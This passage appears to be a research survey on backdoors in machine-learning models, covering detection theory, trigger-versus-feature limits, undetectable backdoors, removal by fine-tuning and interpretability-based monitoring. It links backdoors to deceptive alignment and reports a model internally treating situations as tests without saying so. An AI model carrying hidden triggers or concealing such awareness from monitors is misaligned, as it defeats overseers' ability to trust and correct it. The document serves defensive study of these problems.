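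The defender can inspect the function completely. The trigger has to be random, or the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input.

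If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\varepsilon \cdot \text{VC}(\mathcal{F}))\right)$$

Here $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. The defender nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

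The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. A sample this small has about an 80% chance of containing no inputs whose labels the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this many times and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's label for the suspicious input.

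With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least 98% of the time. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, each sample has only 200 inputs, which is too few to guarantee anything. The theorem also implies that no other strategy could do much better in general. If a class of functions can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, an attacker can use only those inputs and flip the label of one. Every labelling is equally plausible, so the defender cannot tell that the label was flipped.

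Relearning a function can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, the class also has an efficient defence. The converse is false, at least in an idealised model of computation, where they found a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that the class of all circuits of reasonable size has no efficient defence. This doesn't contradict Kaneko, because the attacker in this game writes the backdoored function directly, while a poisoning attacker has to get a training procedure to learn it.

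### A defence that looks inside

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that examines how a function computes its answer. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of tests to a leaf, which holds the answer. A random string of bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given leaf that is 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs get that deep.

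A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to put its trigger in a deep leaf, because changing a shallow leaf would change the answer for too many other inputs. The defender can run the tree once on a suspicious input and flag it if it reaches a deep leaf, which is much faster than relearning the tree.

The same idea can fail for other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that changes the output for a single input. On random data, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a map that scored gates by how unusual their inputs were would show nothing odd, even on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active except on the trigger.

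The researchers are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training but not afterwards. They acknowledge that such a system's trigger would not be chosen at random. They are wary of relearning as a defence against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They see more promise in defences that examine the system's mechanism.

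### Triggers and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender who has the training data still can't tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in a set of training photographs and left the labels unchanged. The trained network tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. A dataset might contain cats in hats anyway, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag these pictures. A backdoor can also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

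Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, such as that triggers are small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a network does, on average, on images with feature $\phi$ when $k$ of its training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such image:

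$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra photograph helps the network recognise it, whereas grass is a weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that appears in equally many training images. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor.

Their method estimates how much each training image affects the network's output on each of the others. They proved that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin relative to the error in these estimates, the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so they used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

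They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks per attack on random subsets of the data. In one case the assumption failed at first because there were so many poisoned images that half of them had as much effect as all of them. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem.

After they removed the most suspicious images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, compared with 11% to 76% before. An older defence did slightly better in six cases but worse in the other two, both clean-label attacks. The older defence assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network on clean data, and Khaddaj and colleagues had noted that clean-label attacks can violate this assumption.

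Their argument about natural features rests on examples, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They considered a detector that must work for every possible distribution of clean data and every poisoning attack that changes the data enough. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, any such detector will do no better than a coin flip in some case, even if it has the training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the number of training examples needed to do better has roughly 3,700 digits. A detector can still work well against particular attacks on particular data. Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often those defences raise false alarms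 on clean ones.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and later work prove that, in some kinds of model, backdoors planted by methods other than poisoning can be undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights.

In those settings, a clean-looking heatmap can't show that a model is safe. Software computes a heatmap from the weights and an input, so inspecting heatmaps is one way of testing the weights. If such inspection could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, the backdoor would not be undetectable. This limit is stronger than the one in the earlier example, where the dormant trigger was missing from every clean map but anyone who read the model's formula could have seen it. A map of a triggered input might still look strange, but the defender would first need such an input.

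Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor that they can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 3 + 4 without asking for it directly, you could pick a random number, say 10, and have the program compute 3 + 10 = 13, then 4 − 10 = −6, and finally 13 + (−6) = 7. If an attacker had corrupted only the answer to 3 + 4, the result would still be correct. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer guards against occasional errors on other inputs.

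Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on machine learning models when the correct labels have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The methods need no access to the weights and no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such defences could eventually work on real models.

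## How far do the theorems reach trained networks and their heatmaps?

The theorems about backdoors hold exactly for the models they describe. They are less informative about a particular trained network when the network, its data or the attack fits their assumptions poorly, which is often the case.

### Assumptions and practice

Wang and colleagues prove their bounds for a trigger that adds the same vector to every input. A white square pasted onto a photograph replaces pixels, so it raises a pixel value of 20 by 235 but a value of 250 by only 5. Blended patterns and warps also change each image differently. Wang and colleagues allow the input to be an embedding, the list of numbers that a network's earlier layers compute from an image. A pasted square might shift every embedding by about the same vector, but someone would have to measure that for each network. If the earlier layers also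 learned from the poisoned data, the theory would leave out much of how the backdoor formed.

They also assume that poisoning doesn't change how quickly the learner's error falls as the amount of data grows. They consider this very likely, and mention a typical rate for smooth functions, $n^{-2/(p+2)}$ for $n$ examples with $p$ features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so halving the error at this rate would take $2^{1537}$ times as much data. Real image classifiers improve much faster. The assumption could still hold for them, but the usual rates don't explain why they learn either the clean or the poisoned data so well.

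Manoj and Blum assume the attacker fully knows the data distribution, but this assumption can sometimes be relaxed. They proved that a random direction can serve as a trigger for a linear classifier if the clean data fill few enough of the available dimensions and the classes are well separated. If the data occupy 100 of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has on average about 3% of its squared length inside those 100. Their results on filtering also assume the defender knows which triggers are possible. This assumption is much harder to relax because the attacker chooses the trigger in secret.

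Memorisation capacity is known only for simple model classes, and there seems to be no figure for a deep network. One of Manoj and Blum's examples is a function on a line that may switch between two labels a limited number of times. If the true function switches twice and the learner allows ten switches, the capacity is at least four, because memorising one extra point takes two switches. A deep network that can memorise shuffled labels has spare capacity, so some backdoor should be possible, as experiments had already shown.

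The number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's theorem is even less informative for deep networks. It grows with the VC dimension, which can be at least as large as the number of weights. With a VC dimension of 11 million and a target success rate of 95%, the formula gives about 220 million poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and real attacks on it succeed with a small fraction of those. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number that is enough even if the learner picks the worst classifier that fits the data, and training evidently doesn't pick that one. Manoj and Blum ran their own trials on handwritten digits and leave open how well their method of detecting poisoned data would work in deep learning.

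Kaneko's theorem holds for any architecture, so it applies more directly to trained language models. But it assumes access to labelled triggers, which a defender usually lacks. If one in a million user inputs contained the trigger, a defender would have to log ten billion inputs to collect 10,000 that contain it, and someone would still have to recognise them.

### Maps of a linear model

For the linear classifier with weights (1, −5), the theory shows which heatmap a defender should use. The clean points lie along the first coordinate, and the trigger adds 0.5 to the second. The table compares this classifier with a nonlinear one, $f(x) = x_1 - 10\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.25)$. Both classifiers give the clean point (1, 0) a score of 1 and the triggered point (1, 0.5) a score of −1.5.

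| Map | Linear, clean point | Linear, triggered point | Nonlinear, clean point | Nonlinear, triggered point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −5) | (1, −5) | (1, 0) | (1, −10) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (1, −2.5) | (1, 0) | (1, −5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −2.5) | (1, 0) | (1, −2.5) |

According to Manoj and Blum's theory, a linear classifier has room for a backdoor in directions where clean data never vary. If such a direction is one of the coordinates, its value is always zero in clean data. Gradient times input multiplies each weight by the input's value, so on clean data this map is also zero there and cannot reveal a backdoor. The plain gradient shows the weight of −5 on the second coordinate for every input. It also measures how vulnerable the classifier is, since adding just over 0.2 to that coordinate turns a score of 1 negative.

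Even then, the −5 in the gradient reveals a vulnerability but doesn't prove an attack. If a coordinate is always zero in the clean training data, fitting those data doesn't change its weight, so an honestly trained classifier could keep whatever random weight it started with.

The advice also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in clean images and the weights are (3.5, −2.5). On the clean point (1, 1), gradient times input gives 3.5 and −2.5, which add up to a score of 1. A trigger that lowers the first pixel by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5 changes the score to −2. The backdoor depends on the difference between the pixels, but a heatmap only shows a separate value for each pixel.

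The plain gradient loses its advantage in the nonlinear model. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so one gradient map describes its response to any trigger. In the nonlinear model, the part that detects the trigger is switched off at the clean point, so all three maps match those of a harmless classifier with weights (1, 0).

Seddik and Seddik's neuron, which responds to the square of one feature, is an intermediate case. Its gradient is

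$$\nabla f(x) = w + \beta\,(u^\top x)\,u$$

They scale $u$ so that $u^\top x$ has a variance of 1 within each class. For the hidden triggers they focus on, $u^\top x$ averages zero on clean data. The detector's part of the gradient is therefore small on most clean inputs, and its average over many of them is close to zero. If the trigger shifts $u^\top x$ by 10, this part is about ten times as large on a triggered input as on a typical clean one.

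The theory implies that measuring how much the gradient varies between clean inputs is a better test for this neuron than looking at any single map. Without poison, $\beta$ is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere, so any variation reveals a detector. But in a deep network, gradients vary between images for many harmless reasons, so the same test would flag every network.

### What a theory of removal would have to predict

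A theory of a defence such as Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) would have to explain why training on clean images changes how a network responds to triggered ones. In the linear example, training on clean points doesn't change the response to triggered ones. The second weight doesn't affect the clean points' scores, so fine-tuning leaves it at −5 however many clean points the defender has.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) argues similarly that fine-tuning a deep network on clean images barely changes the backdoor's neurons, because those images don't activate them and their gradients are therefore close to zero. But in Li and colleagues' tests of NAD, fine-tuning alone weakened BadNets far more than fine-pruning, which deletes such neurons before fine-tuning. The argument would lead us to expect the reverse, so the backdoor in that network probably relied on neurons that clean images also activate.

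A small change to the linear example lets the defender remove the backdoor. Suppose the second coordinate of each clean point is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and the defender minimises half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the second weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999. After 400 steps, the weight has shrunk from −5 to −3.35 and the triggered point (1, 0.5) still scores −0.68, so the attack works. After 1,000 steps, the weight is −1.84, the score is 0.08 and the attack fails. The classifier classifies every clean point correctly throughout.

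The number of steps needed to remove a trigger is roughly inversely proportional to the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues showed that triggers work best in the direction where clean data vary least, so in this model the most effective triggers are also the slowest to remove. Researchers could test whether this holds for trained networks by varying only the trigger's direction.

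*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves a more general result for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so have a single minimum. Enough fine-tuning on clean data then always removes the backdoor, and stronger poisoning takes more steps to remove. The theorem applies to the modified example but not to the original, whose loss is flat in the direction of the second weight.

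Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses, so where training starts can affect where it ends. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning often stays trapped in a "backdoor region" around the starting weights, even when it uses all the available clean data. Its results suggest that moving the weights further from that starting point lowers the attack success rate. *Fine-Pruning* had proposed adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise amounts to training from scratch, but left open how much noise a defender would need.

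Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters more for triggered images than for clean ones. On one type of network, fine-tuning and NAD raised unusually low clean accuracy in poisoned models to the same narrow range, 90.0% to 93.5%, but the backdoors of several attacks nearly always survived. We would expect this if the loss curves steeply in directions that affect clean images and is almost flat in directions that affect only triggered ones.

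Another explanation is based on the sharpness of the loss. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that poisoned networks settle in sharper minima than clean ones, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Their defences move the network to a smoother minimum. But the rescaling of ReLU layers that brightens a map also changes the sharpness, and it leaves every prediction the same, so sharpness alone can't determine whether a backdoor survives. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it has no theoretical guarantee of removing the backdoor. The 2023 paper leaves the mathematics to future work, which it says should cover the number of clean samples, training steps and tuned layers.

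One way the number of clean samples could matter is that a small sample may contain no image that varies in the trigger's direction. If only one clean image in a thousand did, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none, and fine-tuning on it would then do nothing to the backdoor. For a sample of 2,500, the chance would be 8%. NAD worked much better with 5% of the training data than with 1%, which fits this explanation but also many others. A useful theory would predict in advance how well the defence works at every sample size.

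For NAD, a theory would also have to explain what the map loss adds and how a student can end up cleaner than its teacher. It should predict NAD's failures, including its dependence on the learning-rate schedule used in the original training on poisoned data.

### Does a defence need a theory?

One view is that strong testing is enough to justify using a defence, provided it lowers the attack success rate across many attacks, datasets and separately trained networks, and people who know how it works have tried to defeat it. NAD's measured results would be the same even if its explanation were wrong, and a theorem about normally distributed data offers little extra assurance to someone running a road-sign classifier.

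The opposing view is that without a theory, nobody knows where a defence stops working. Tests cover only the attacks and settings that somebody thought to try. NAD's original results did not indicate that it would do so badly against BadNets in another set-up.

Testing a defence can justify claims about the tested conditions, and testing it against attacks designed to defeat it can justify somewhat broader claims. Claims about attacks nobody has tried are usually the weakest. Papers tend to support them by explaining why the defence works, but an untested explanation broadens the claim without adding evidence. A theory helps support these claims only if researchers can check its assumptions on the network in question.

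In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised papers that present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's activations during training. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which they didn't define precisely, and later papers repeated this explanation as fact even though other work cast doubt on it. Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to speculation that is clearly labelled. By that standard, Li and colleagues could have kept their account of how NAD redirects attention if they had labelled it as conjecture.

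Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that work on saliency maps and single neurons relies too much on intuition, and that researchers should state hypotheses that evidence could refute. Li and colleagues made one such prediction, that NAD would work much less well with a trigger in the centre of the image. NAD succeeded there, so the defence worked better than they had predicted, but the result was evidence against the explanation behind their prediction.

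### Full explanations and practical tools

Researchers who study language models face a similar choice between understanding a network fully and building tools that work well enough to use. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, in terms of their components and how these interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

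One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems, need to be investigated. Lindsey says that some monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

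*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

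Like heatmaps, these descriptions can mislead because they are easy to read and seem plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still include false statements. They therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress with experiments.

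Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks arbitrarily pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

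If that is right, researchers could look for a trigger detector among a network's neurons before and after a repair. They would still have to intervene on those neurons to show that the neurons cause the attack. Knowing how one repaired network works also wouldn't by itself predict what the same training would do to another.
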